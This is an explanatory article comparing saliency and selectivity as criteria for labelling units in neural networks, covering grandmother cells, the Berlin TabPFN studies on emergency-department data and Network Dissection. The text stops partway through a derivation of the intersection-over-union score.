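# Selectivity versus saliency as criteria for identifying interpretable units in deep networks

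## What saliency and selectivity measure, and how they come apart

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", by passing numbers through many layers of small components called units. A typical unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight and adds up the products. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This kind of unit is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), and its output is called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are mostly right. Nobody decides in advance what units in the middle layers should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

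The usual way to find out what a unit responds to comes from neuroscience. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes how physiologists characterize a nerve cell by the stimulus that excites it most, and how machine learning researchers adopted this method. It works for some units in image networks. Units in early layers respond to edges, later ones to textures, and those in the final layer to whole objects, but for many units in between, nobody can find a description that is meaningful to people.

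A unit can be a single neuron, a feature map (the grid of activations that one filter produces across an image), or a feature that a second network has learned from the activations of the first. To label a unit with a concept, researchers run many inputs through the network, some with the concept and some without, and compare the unit's activations. A concept is a property of inputs that people can name, such as "dog", "striped" or "heart failure". A class is a concept that the network's designers trained it to output.

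A "dog unit" could be a unit whose activity correlates strongly with the presence of dogs, which is called saliency, or a unit that responds only to dogs, which is called selectivity. A unit can be high in one and low in the other, and neither guarantees that the network relies on the unit.

### The grandmother cell

The wish for labelled units is older than deep learning, and its best-known example, the grandmother cell, began as a joke. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces it to a course that Jerry Lettvin taught at MIT around 1969. In his story, a neurosurgeon in the Urals found some 18,000 neurons that responded only to a mother, whether alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. The surgeon removed all of them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, and then moved on to grandmother cells. After the operation, Portnoy still remembered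 the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but had no idea who had cooked them.

The term "grandmother cell" came to mean a neuron that responds to one complex, meaningful thing and nothing else. Jerzy Konorski, a Polish physiologist whom Lettvin had not read, had already seriously proposed much the same idea, calling such cells gnostic neurons. In the opposing view, ensemble coding, only the pattern of activity across many cells identifies a grandmother. One of these cells responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several old women.

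Lettvin's story makes three claims about its cells: they respond only to the mother, they respond to her however she appears, and without them the patient loses the concept of her. Real neurons rarely meet all three conditions. Gross writes that even the most selective face cells in monkeys usually fire, if more weakly, to a variety of faces. Quiroga (2005) reported human neurons that came closer, firing to strikingly different pictures of the same person and, in some cases, to the person's written name. Neuroscientists now call these concept cells. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that they respond on average to 1–3% of the pictures shown, so they are very selective but not limited to one concept each. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) shows a cell that fired to photographs and the name of the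 actor Mr. T, and also to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films.

How selective a cell looks also depends on what the experimenters show it. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one of its pictures, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name. It also notes that any of the silent units might have qualified if the experiment had included the right concept.

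Gross also points out that a brain could hold many grandmother cells for the same grandmother, so losing one or two would do no harm. A perfectly selective cell can therefore be dispensable, which matters for artificial networks too. The term "grandmother cell" also never became precise. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, observes that neuroscientists did not settle whether such a cell should respond to *my* grandmother or to *a* grandmother. Researchers have less excuse for this vagueness in artificial networks, where they can record every unit on every input.

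### Definitions

A unit's saliency for a concept is how strongly its activity is associated with that concept, regardless of what else the unit responds to. One measure of saliency is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the unit's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. Selectivity is the degree to which the unit's response is confined to one concept. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) uses these terms for its two measures. Much of the earlier literature makes the same distinction under other names or does not make it at all.

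For selectivity towards classes, the standard number is the class selectivity index of Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, who adapted it from neuroscience. They run a test set through the network and average the unit's activation separately for each class. (For a feature map they first average over the whole grid.) Call the highest of these class averages *m*, and the mean activation over all the other classes *r*. Then

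class selectivity index = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

The index is 0 if the unit's mean activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for one class only. It always lies between 0 and 1 because ReLU activations are never negative. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit carrying a little information about every class gets a low score, so they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which should pick out units that are informative about several classes.

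Precision and recall need a threshold above which the unit counts as firing. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept among those that make the unit fire. Recall, also known as sensitivity or hit rate, is the share of inputs that make the unit fire among those containing the concept. Lettvin's mother cells had perfect precision and recall because they fired for every mother and for nothing else.

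Many units are far from selective for a single concept. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts, such as dogs and staircases, is polysemantic, and no single label fits it.

All of these quantities come from observing the unit's activity. To learn whether the network depends on the unit, researchers remove its influence, or ablate it, usually by fixing its activation at zero. A unit's importance is how much its ablation reduces the network's performance, either overall or on one class. This figure depends on the method of ablation. When Morcos and colleagues fixed units at their average activation instead of zero, performance fell further. Whether selective units are also the important ones has to be tested, and the researchers who tested it disagreed for some years.

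### Two units that respond to dogs

An invented example shows how much the two criteria can differ. It has 1,000 images, 250 each of dogs, cats, cars and trees, and two units whose activation is either 1 or 0. Unit A fires on every dog image and on half the images in each other class. Unit B fires on only 25 images, all of dogs.

| Measure, for "dog" | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that make it fire | 625 | 25 |
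| Mutual information | 0.204 bits | 0.051 bits |
| Class selectivity index | 0.33 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.10 |

A is the better dog unit by mutual information, scoring four times as high as B, but B is much better by the selectivity index or by precision.

A's mean activation is 1 on dogs and 0.5 on everything else, so its index is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. B's mean activation is 0.1 on dogs and 0 on everything else, so its index is 0.1 / 0.1, or 1. The index has no penalty for missed cases. The 0.1 cancels, so B would still score 1 if it fired on only one dog out of 250.

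Mutual information measures how much knowing whether a unit fires reduces the uncertainty about whether an image shows a dog. One image in four shows a dog, so the uncertainty starts at 0.811 bits, which is the most any unit could remove. When A fires, the chance of a dog is 40%, and the uncertainty rises to 0.971 bits. When A is silent, there is certainly no dog, and the uncertainty is zero. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur (625 and 375 images) leaves 0.607 bits, so A's mutual information is 0.204 bits. All of this reduction comes from A's silence, which rules dogs out. When B fires, the image certainly shows a dog, but B fires on only 25 images, and in the other 975 the chance of a dog drops only from 25% to 23%.

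Both numbers are valid, and which one matters depends on how the unit will be used. An alarm that must never miss a dog can be built starting from unit A, but unit B is no use for it. Inferring that a picture contains a dog because a unit fires requires unit B, since the same inference from unit A would be wrong three times in five.

Suppose instead that a unit gives 1 on every dog and 0.5 on every other image. Its selectivity index is 0.33, the same as A's, because the index depends only on average activations. But its activation is now enough to determine whether an image contains a dog, so its mutual information is the full 0.811 bits. Its precision depends on the threshold, and is 1 at a threshold of 0.75 but 0.25 at a threshold of 0.25. A unit that fires on everything *except* dogs also has 0.811 bits of mutual information, because mutual information measures association in either direction,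 but its precision and recall for "dog" are zero. Whether to label such a unit "dog" is a matter of taste.

The choice of concepts matters at least as much. Suppose that B's 25 dogs are the only spaniels in the set. For "spaniel", B has a recall of 1 and supplies 0.169 bits, which is the concept's full entropy, while A supplies 0.017. Once "spaniel" is added to the list of concepts, saliency and selectivity both rank B above A. A unit that looks narrow and unreliable may therefore be a good detector for a concept missing from the list.

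### Why the size of an activation is not a measure of saliency

The size of an activation on its own is close to arbitrary. So even if saliency means responding strongly, looking for the units with the largest activations on dogs is a poor substitute for the information theory.

*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) describes how a ReLU unit's activations can be rescaled without changing the function the network computes. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, since a positive input stays positive and a negative one still gives zero. Suppose a unit outputs 0.3 on some image and feeds the next layer through a weight of 2, contributing 0.6. If its incoming weights and its bias (the constant it adds to the weighted sum) are multiplied by ten, it outputs 3. Dividing the outgoing weight by ten, to 0.2, keeps the contribution at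 0.6. If all the unit's outgoing weights are divided by ten, the network computes the same function on every image, although the unit's activations are ten times as large.

In the example, this means B's mean activation on dogs, which is a tenth of A's, can become equal to A's or a hundred times greater without any change in what the network does. A ranking by raw activation could therefore put the units in any order. The problem extends beyond plain ReLU networks. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) also lists a scaling symmetry for networks with batch normalization, a common technique that brings each unit's activity to a standard spread.

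Training does not guarantee that the units with large activations are the ones that matter. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) describes a small model in which eight units start out with the same feature and the same contribution to the output. One has a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, and the other seven have the reverse. After training, the first unit carries the whole of the learned feature. The other seven contribute nothing because their outgoing weights have shrunk to zero, but their incoming weights are still large. For the degree of imbalance in Wang's simulation, the formulas put the length of the incoming weight vector at about 5.7 for each of these seven units and about 0.18 for the useful one. The activations of the seven are therefore, on average, about 32 times as large. This is a toy model with random inputs, set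 up so that one unit would clearly dominate, and real networks will seldom show such an extreme mismatch, but it shows that the training process does not rule one out.

Strength therefore has to be measured relative to something. The selectivity index is a fraction that compares a unit's activity on one class with its activity on the others, so multiplying all the activations by ten cancels out. Mutual information also stays the same, because it depends only on how well the activations separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it. Precision and recall don't change either if the threshold scales with the unit's activations, for instance if it always marks the unit's own top 1%. With a single fixed threshold for all units, they would again depend on the scale of the activations.

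### Two other meanings of "saliency"

The word has two other established uses in machine learning, and both can mislead a reader who comes across them in the same literature.

A saliency map shows which parts of an input influenced an output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take one image and one class, and calculate how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The size of that derivative sets the pixel's brightness in the map; for a colour image, they use the largest value across the three colour channels. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map, and the bright pixels tend to lie on the object. The map describes the pixels of one image and doesn't label any unit inside the network. Knauer and colleagues cite this paper for the term "saliency" but measure a different quantity.

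The term "saliency" was used earlier in pruning, which means making a network smaller by deleting weights. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla define the saliency of a weight as the change in the training objective that deleting it would cause. Testing every weight this way would take too long, so they estimate the change as half the curvature of the error times the square of the weight. The curvature is how sharply the error bends upwards as the weight moves away from its trained value. They contrast this estimate with the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency". In their network for reading handwritten digits, deleting weights by estimated saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones. The rescaling trick also leaves their estimate unchanged, because making a weight ten times as large makes its square a hundred times larger and the curvature a hundred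 times smaller.

Work on large language models still uses saliency in this sense. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, scores each weight by how much the loss is expected to rise if that weight is removed. This is nearly the definition of importance given above, applied to a single weight instead of a unit. The score doesn't involve any concept, so a weight can be highly salient for pruning even when nobody knows what it does.

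## Searching a medical prediction model for units that are both salient and selective

Much of the research on interpretable units uses only one of the two criteria. In two studies, a group in Berlin scored every unit of a network on both and looked for units that did well on each. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) introduced the approach in January. In April, Knauer and colleagues revised the measures and built them into ConceptTracer, an interactive tool for browsing the scores.

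Both studies examine TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. A user gives it rows with known answers and new rows without them, and it predicts the missing answers in a single pass without changing its weights. It learned to do this by training on a very large number of synthetic tables.

The table in this case records visits to the emergency department of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from 2011 to 2019. Each row describes one visit with 64 features, such as vital signs, the main complaint, earlier hospital stays and chronic illnesses. TabPFN had to predict four outcomes from what the staff knew at triage: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, a "critical outcome" (either of those two), and admission to hospital.

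The researchers used diagnostic codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) as concepts. These codes come in three levels. For example, R stands for signs and symptoms, R57 for shock and R570 for cardiogenic shock. TabPFN's task was to predict the four outcomes, not the codes, so any unit that tracks a code does so as a by-product.

The full training set has 353,150 visits, but TabPFN can take only a limited number of rows, and deaths are rare. Knauer and Rodner therefore drew smaller, more balanced samples, ranging from 512 visits for mortality to 10,000 for hospital admission. The network predicted well on all four tasks. Given one patient with the outcome and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with the outcome 79% to 88% of the time.

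The January version of TabPFN has 12 layers, and after each layer it represents a row by 192 numbers. Counting each number as a unit gives 2,304 units. Unlike ReLU outputs, these numbers can be negative, so the class selectivity index could fall outside the range 0 to 1. Mutual information can still be used with negative numbers.

### Saliency as a rank

Knauer and Rodner start by calculating the mutual information between every unit and every concept. They do not use this number directly as the saliency. Instead, they rank all the units for each concept and convert the rank into a surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a probability. If a unit ranks *k*th out of *N* units for some concept, then

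saliency = −ln(*k* / *N*)

The best of 2,304 units scores ln 2,304, or 7.74. The unit in 48th place scores half of that, and the last unit scores 0. Selectivity is then the share of a unit's total saliency that belongs to one concept:

selectivity = saliency for this concept / sum of the unit's saliencies for all *C* concepts

A unit that ranks equally high for 24 concepts has a selectivity of 1/24, or about 0.04, for each of them. A unit can have a selectivity of 1 for a concept only if it ranks last among all the units for every other concept.

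Ranking puts rare and common concepts on the same scale. Raw mutual information would favour common diagnoses, because there is little uncertainty to remove about a diagnosis that almost nobody has, so no unit can provide many bits about it. However, ranking also makes the saliency independent of how strong the association is. The top-ranked unit for each diagnosis gets the maximum saliency of 7.74 even if it provides only a thousandth of a bit, and this would be true even if the diagnoses had been assigned at random.

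### The Pareto front and its knee

Each pair of a unit and a concept now has two scores, and the pair with the highest saliency is rarely the most selective. The Pareto front is the set of pairs that no other pair beats on one score without being worse on the other. These pairs form the outer edge of the points in a plot of saliency against selectivity. The edge shows how much of one score we lose by choosing a pair with more of the other.

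To pick a single pair from the front, Knauer and Rodner rescale both scores to between 0 and 1, add them, and take the pair with the highest sum, which they call the knee point. Because saliency is logarithmic, dropping a few places near the top of the ranking lowers it considerably. Falling from first to fifth place lowers the rescaled saliency by about 0.21, so the pair needs at least that much more rescaled selectivity to compensate. Weighting the two scores equally is a convention, and someone building an alarm might reasonably give saliency more weight and end up with a different unit.

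Most units were neither salient nor selective for any code. The knee points for the four tasks are listed below, with ranks calculated from the published surprisals.

| Task | Unit | Concept | Rank | Surprisal | Selectivity | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 113 in layer 12 | Q, congenital malformations | 5 | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospital admission | 49 in layer 8 | V, transport accidents | 7 | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
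| Death in hospital | 78 in layer 9 | V, transport accidents | 7 | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | 62 in layer 1 | V, transport accidents | 1 | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The highest selectivity in the study was 0.73, which Knauer and Rodner call moderate, and they accept that they found no grandmother cells. Two of the four knee points were statistically significant. The unit for critical outcomes is highly salient but not very selective. No other unit carries more information about transport accidents, so its saliency for them is as high as the measure allows, but 70% of its total saliency is for other diagnoses, and its *p*-value is 1.00.

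Congenital malformations and traffic accidents are surprising top results for such a search. Knauer and Rodner suggest that unit 49 may combine signs of a chest injury, because low oxygen and an urgent triage category are among the three input features most closely related to its activity in accident cases. However, the feature they list first is the number of hospital stays in the past three months, which has no obvious connection with a car crash. Any ranking of the 64 features would produce a top three, and it is usually possible to find an explanation that fits them. I would need evidence that the unit responds specifically to chest injuries before accepting this explanation.

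### What the significance test can detect

A *p*-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if units and concepts were unrelated. For saliency, Knauer and Rodner use the rank, *k* / *N*, since an unrelated unit is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. For a selectivity of *s*, they derive (1 − *s*)^(*C* − 1), assuming that an unrelated unit's saliencies for different concepts are independent. Because they run two tests on each of *NC* pairs, some scores will be high by chance, so they multiply the smaller of the two *p*-values by 2*NC* and cap the result at 1.

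This correction makes it impossible for saliency to reach significance. The smallest possible *p*-value for a rank is 1/*N*, for the unit in first place. Multiplying it by 2*NC* gives 2*C*, which is 48 for 24 concepts and would still be 2 for a single concept. A larger network would not help, because *N* cancels. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively determines which results are significant. Their abstract still reports "statistically significant saliency and selectivity", although only selectivity could have passed the test.

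The threshold for selectivity depends heavily on the number of concepts. The paper lists 24 top-level ICD categories, but the formula reproduces the published *p*-values only with about 20 concepts for intensive care, 18 for hospital admission and 16 for death in hospital. The mortality unit's selectivity of 0.53 gives the published *p*-value of 0.89 with 16 concepts, but would have given 0.003, and a third significant result, with 24.

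The independence assumptions are also doubtful, as Knauer and Rodner point out. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured the effective number of directions in which the 192 units in each layer of this version of TabPFN vary. Averaged over 49 other datasets, it was between 10 and 42, depending on the layer. Many units therefore largely duplicate one another, so correcting for 2,304 separate units is probably too strict.

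Dependence between concepts can cause the opposite error. A unit whose activity is mostly noise may rank near the bottom for all the common diagnoses, where data are plentiful, but rank high for a rare one by chance. That single high rank would make up most of the unit's total saliency, making its selectivity high. The formula may greatly underestimate the probability of such a profile.

### The April revision

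In ConceptTracer, Knauer and colleagues dropped the ranks and defined saliency as the mutual information itself, normalized to run from 0 to 1. Selectivity is again one concept's share of the unit's total. A unit that ranks first but carries almost no information now gets a saliency near zero.

They also replaced the formulas for the *p*-values with a permutation test. They repeatedly shuffled the diagnoses among the visits and recalculated the scores to see what chance alone produces. Each visit's codes moved together, so diagnoses that often occur together still did so after the shuffle. To allow for the number of pairs, they compared each real score with the highest scores in the shuffled data. Saliency can now reach significance on its own. As in January, they merged the two *p*-values with a Bonferroni correction. The standard version of this correction establishes only that at least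 one of the two scores beats chance.

Chance is an odd baseline for selectivity. Shuffling brings every saliency close to zero, but one of them can still easily be a large share of their sum. A unit that carries real information about several related diagnoses may have a smaller share than some of these chance results. The test therefore does not compare a unit's selectivity with that of other informative units.

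The researchers also removed test-set patients from the training set and dropped diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases, since many codes had only a handful. This cut the most detailed level from 5,684 concepts to 354 and the middle level from 1,239 to 282, but kept all 24 top-level categories. They switched to a newer version of TabPFN, which had 24 layers of 192 units, or 4,608 units in all.

Fewer than 1% of these units (at most 46) were significantly salient and selective for any concept. None of the concepts from the January knee points appeared on the April fronts. For intensive care and for critical outcomes, the fronts contained only mental and behavioural disorders (F) and one of their subcategories, depressive episode (F32). The front for hospital admission contained these two and heart failure. The mortality front contained cancers, obesity, circulatory diseases and a group of fluid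 and electrolyte disorders.

The model version, saliency measure, concept list and patient sample all changed between the two studies, so we can't tell which change caused the labels to shift from traffic accidents to depression. The change from ranks to amounts of information is a plausible contributor, because a rare diagnosis can rank high by luck. Whatever the cause, the labels from one study are a poor guide to those from the other.

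Two of the April units show what such a label might mean. Unit 162 in layer 0 responds to E87, a group of electrolyte and acid-base disorders, and its saliency is 0.12 lower for the neighbouring code E86, loss of fluid volume. TabPFN's input has only one feature for both fluid and electrolyte disorders, so the unit seems to separate diagnoses that the input combines. Unit 145 in layer 22 responds to circulatory diseases in general, and among patients who have them its activity is closely related to the input features for irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure, so it seems to combine several inputs into a broader category. In both cases the input already contains something close to the concept, so part of the unit's saliency may come from passing that feature along.

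### Why probes miss the selective units

Both studies compare their search with sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from the activations of only a few of a network's units, in this case one. The researchers chose that unit either by training one classifier on all the units and taking the unit that contributed most to its predictions, or by training a separate classifier on each unit and taking the unit whose classifier predicted best.

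In January, the exhaustive search beat both kinds of probe on all four tasks. This was partly guaranteed, because the search scores every pair on the measures that define the front, so no probe can find a pair beyond the front. How much the probes miss is more informative. In April, the probes recovered part of the fronts but missed the most selective pairs.

A probe looks for the unit that best predicts a diagnosis, whether or not that unit also predicts ten others, so it searches for saliency alone. In the invented dog example, a probe for "dog" would choose unit A, which fires on every dog and half of everything else, over unit B, which fires on a few dogs and nothing else. Scoring every pair also takes little compute because it requires no second network, whereas sparse autoencoders have to learn their features in a compute-intensive training run.

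### How the list of concepts changes the score

Selectivity is a share, so it depends on which other concepts are in the total. Knauer and colleagues note that shorter lists of concepts tend to give higher selectivity. A unit that is equally informative about every concept has a share of 0.003 on a list of 354 concepts and 0.042 on a list of 24. The study's results show the same pattern, as the significant pairs fell into two clusters, with low selectivity for the detailed and middle-level codes and higher selectivity for the top-level categories.

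This affects how to read the fronts for intensive care and critical outcomes, where the only two concepts were F, from the list of 24, and F32, from the list of 282. If F32 has the lower selectivity, as the clusters suggest, it can only be on the front because its saliency is higher. The apparent trade-off between two kinds of unit could then come largely from the lengths of the two lists.

Overlapping concepts have an even larger effect. In the dog example, unit B's share for "dog" is 0.62 when the list consists of dogs, cats, cars and trees. If B's 25 dogs are the only spaniels, adding "spaniel" to the list lowers B's share for "dog" to 0.20, even though the unit and the images haven't changed. Diagnoses often overlap in this way because one patient can have several related illnesses.

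### A unit that fires only for dogs can score lower

The same example shows a deeper problem with measuring selectivity as a share of mutual information. The calculation below uses invented units and does not come from either study. It applies the April formula to units A and B, and to a perfect dog unit that fires on all 250 dogs and nothing else. The four concepts are equally common, so the normalization cancels out of the shares.

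| | Unit A | Unit B | Perfect dog unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits about dogs | 0.204 | 0.051 | 0.811 |
| Bits about cats (same for cars and trees) | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.123 |
| Selectivity for "dog" | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Unit A has the highest selectivity score of the three, although it fires on half of the cats, cars and trees. The perfect dog unit scores lower, even though it meets the definition of a grandmother cell.

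This happens because the less often a unit fires on cats, the more its firing lowers the chance that the image is a cat. Unit B never fires on cats, so when it does fire, the image is certainly not a cat. Mutual information includes this evidence against cats, and the formula counts it as saliency for "cat". Unit A fires on cats almost as often as on images in general, so its firing only lowers the chance of a cat from 25% to 20%. A carries 13 times as much information about dogs as about cats, while B carries only about 5 times as much.

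The January formula does no better on this example. A carries more information than B about all four concepts, so it ranks first and has a selectivity of 0.25 for each. B ranks last for each and all its saliencies are zero, so its selectivity is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A network of two units is an extreme case, but it shows that a unit's selectivity under the January formula depends on the other units in the network.

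Researchers who sort documents by topic encountered the same property of mutual information much earlier. Zheng, Wu and Srihari, in *Feature Selection for Text Categorization on Imbalanced Data*, call mutual information a two-sided measure and define a signed version, which is positive if a word indicates that a document belongs to a category and negative if it indicates the opposite.

If only positive associations counted, B would no longer be penalized for ruling out cats, but A and B would both score 1. A's association with cats is negative too, because it fires on 50% of cats but 62.5% of all images. Precision and the class selectivity index do separate the units, because they depend on how often or how strongly a unit fires for other concepts rather than on what can be inferred from its firing.

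How often this reversal happens in the hospital data is unknown. Patients can have several diagnoses at once, whereas each image in the example shows only one thing. Neither study reports precision or recall for its units. A selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations therefore does not show how often the unit is active for patients without them.

### Whether the labels last, and whether the network needs the units

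TabPFN works out each task from the table it receives, so a unit's role may change from one table to the next. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, gave it many small tables, each built from a linear rule with different coefficients. They had little success reading the coefficients from its activations with a single probe for all the tables. When they merged the tables into one, with an extra column showing which rule applied, a probe succeeded. They conclude that TabPFN encodes the coefficients differently for each table, though they suspect the successful probe partly learned to recognize the individual rules.

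The January knee points are consistent with this. Transport accidents were the concept in three of the four tasks, but each time the unit was different and in a different layer, even though all the patients came from the same hospital. A label such as "the transport accident unit" may therefore apply only to one table and one prediction task.

Labels are even less likely to carry over to a different model. Both studies examined versions that Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, has since replaced. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied TabPFN-3, which has 24 main layers with 512 units each instead of 192. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) describes a successor with 220 million parameters, compared with 7 million in the January model and 11 million in the April one. Researchers can apply the same measures to these networks, but they have to search for units again.

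Neither Berlin study ablated any units, so neither shows whether TabPFN relies on the ones it found. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, call the January evidence correlational for this reason. They ablated attention heads rather than units in TabPFN-2.5. These heads control how much each part of a row draws on the other parts. Two heads in the first layer were equally selective, in that both concentrated on a few parts of the row. Removing one changed the predictions more than removing any other head in the network, while removing the other had almost no effect. The experiment shows that a selective component of this model can be dispensable, although it used synthetic arithmetic tables, and concentrated attention is different from selectivity for a diagnosis.

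The January test may also have missed an important part of the network. The knee point with the *p*-value of 1.00 is in the first layer. When Biloš and colleagues disabled part of one layer at a time, disabling part of the first layer did the most damage on 38 of 49 datasets. They removed far more than a single unit, so unit 62 itself may still be unimportant. Only ablating it on the hospital data would show whether it is.

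## Network Dissection and what its overlap score rewards

The Berlin group gave each pair of a unit and a concept two scores, while earlier work on image networks usually used one. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared every unit with more than a thousand visual concepts by measuring how far the regions that most excite the unit overlap with the regions that show the concept. This score drops if the unit fires outside the concept or misses parts of it, so it combines selectivity and saliency. How much each criterion counts depends on details of the method that are easy to overlook.

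### From activations to a label

The units here are feature maps. Matching a feature map with a concept requires images marked to show where the concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing image collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels belong to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel on a black cat's leg has three labels, "cat", "leg" and "black".

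The procedure for each unit has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position in its grid.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at exactly 0.5% of all these positions.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the label mask by interpolating between neighbouring values. The pixels that reach the threshold form the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both masks and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them, adding up over all images before dividing.
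5. Take the concept with the highest result. If the result is above 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

The ratio in the fourth step is the intersection over union (IoU). With *M* for the unit's mask and *L* for the concept's mask,

IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

The sums include only images with labels in the concept's category, since a texture photograph without object labels can't show whether a unit detects dogs. To describe a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects.

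Network Dissection also reports a human check of the labels. Raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. For the fifth layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Since the raters saw only patches where the unit was highly active, they could notice false alarms but not misses.

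### The counts of 2017

The main architectures in these experiments date from 2012 to 2016, so the counts are dated, but they shaped what people expected to find inside a network. Lower layers had detectors for colours and textures, and higher layers had detectors for objects. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, breaks down the AlexNet units that raters found interpretable. The first layer had 57, including 36 for colours and 19 for textures, and the fifth had 194, including 114 for objects.

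By the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, the order was ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet. Networks trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, had more than those trained on ImageNet, where the classes are objects. The likely reason is that recognizing a kitchen requires recognizing several things in it. Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017), in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give exact counts of object detectors for two architectures:

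| Network | Trained on | Units in the layer | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

Much of ResNet's lead comes from its larger layer, which has eight times as many units as AlexNet's. Its 774 detectors make up 38% of its units, compared with 32% for AlexNet on the same data. Zhou and colleagues concede that counting unique detectors may favour large networks, and VGG ranks first by the ratio of unique detectors to units. Tripling AlexNet's fifth layer to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

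The number of units that matched concepts also varied with the training task. According to MIT CSAIL's dissection reports, 102 of the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places matched a concept with an IoU of at least 0.04, covering 64 concepts in total. In a network trained to predict the sound that goes with a video frame, a task that needs no human labels, 48 of 256 units met the same threshold, covering 21 concepts, and many of those units matched textures.

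A network can have many detectors before it has learned much. After about 1,100 training steps, 166 of the 384 units in the fourth layer of the Places network matched a concept with an IoU of at least 0.04. Together they covered 20 concepts, and many of them were labelled "grass", which is presumably easy to find by colour and texture alone. The standard version of this network trained for 300,000 steps, and object detectors began to emerge in its fifth layer only at around 10,000. Many units can match the same easy concept, which is a good reason to count concepts rather than units.

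### Rotating the units away

Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, labelling individual units would be pointless, because any direction in activation space would do equally well. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer. They used a random rotation to replace each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256, then ran Network Dissection on the mixtures.

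The number of unique detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew, and the fully rotated layer had 80% fewer than the original. Yet a rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by applying the reverse rotation to its input. The network can therefore still compute exactly the same function.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn from a rotated layer without being given the reverse rotation. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3%, then reinitialized and retrained the upper layers. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. So the alignment between units and concepts is real, since random directions mostly lack it, but the network can classify scenes almost as well without it.

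The 80% figure depends on the cut-off. Many of the units in the Places report score between 0.04 and 0.06, so a modest loss of overlap would remove them from the count. Bau and colleagues reply that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. A stable ranking supports the direction of the result more than its size.

Rotation also showed that the top images can be misleading. For some concepts, such as heads, the patches that activated a random mixture of units most strongly looked highly consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. An AlexNet with batch normalization was slightly more accurate than the standard one (50.5% against about 50.0%) but had far fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the normalization makes it easier for training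 to rotate the units.

### What it takes to score 0.04

IoU is a combination of precision and recall. Precision is the overlap divided by the area of the unit's mask, and recall is the overlap divided by the area of the concept's mask. The union is the sum of both areas minus the overlap, because the sum counts the overlap twice. Dividing the union by the overlap therefore gives

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

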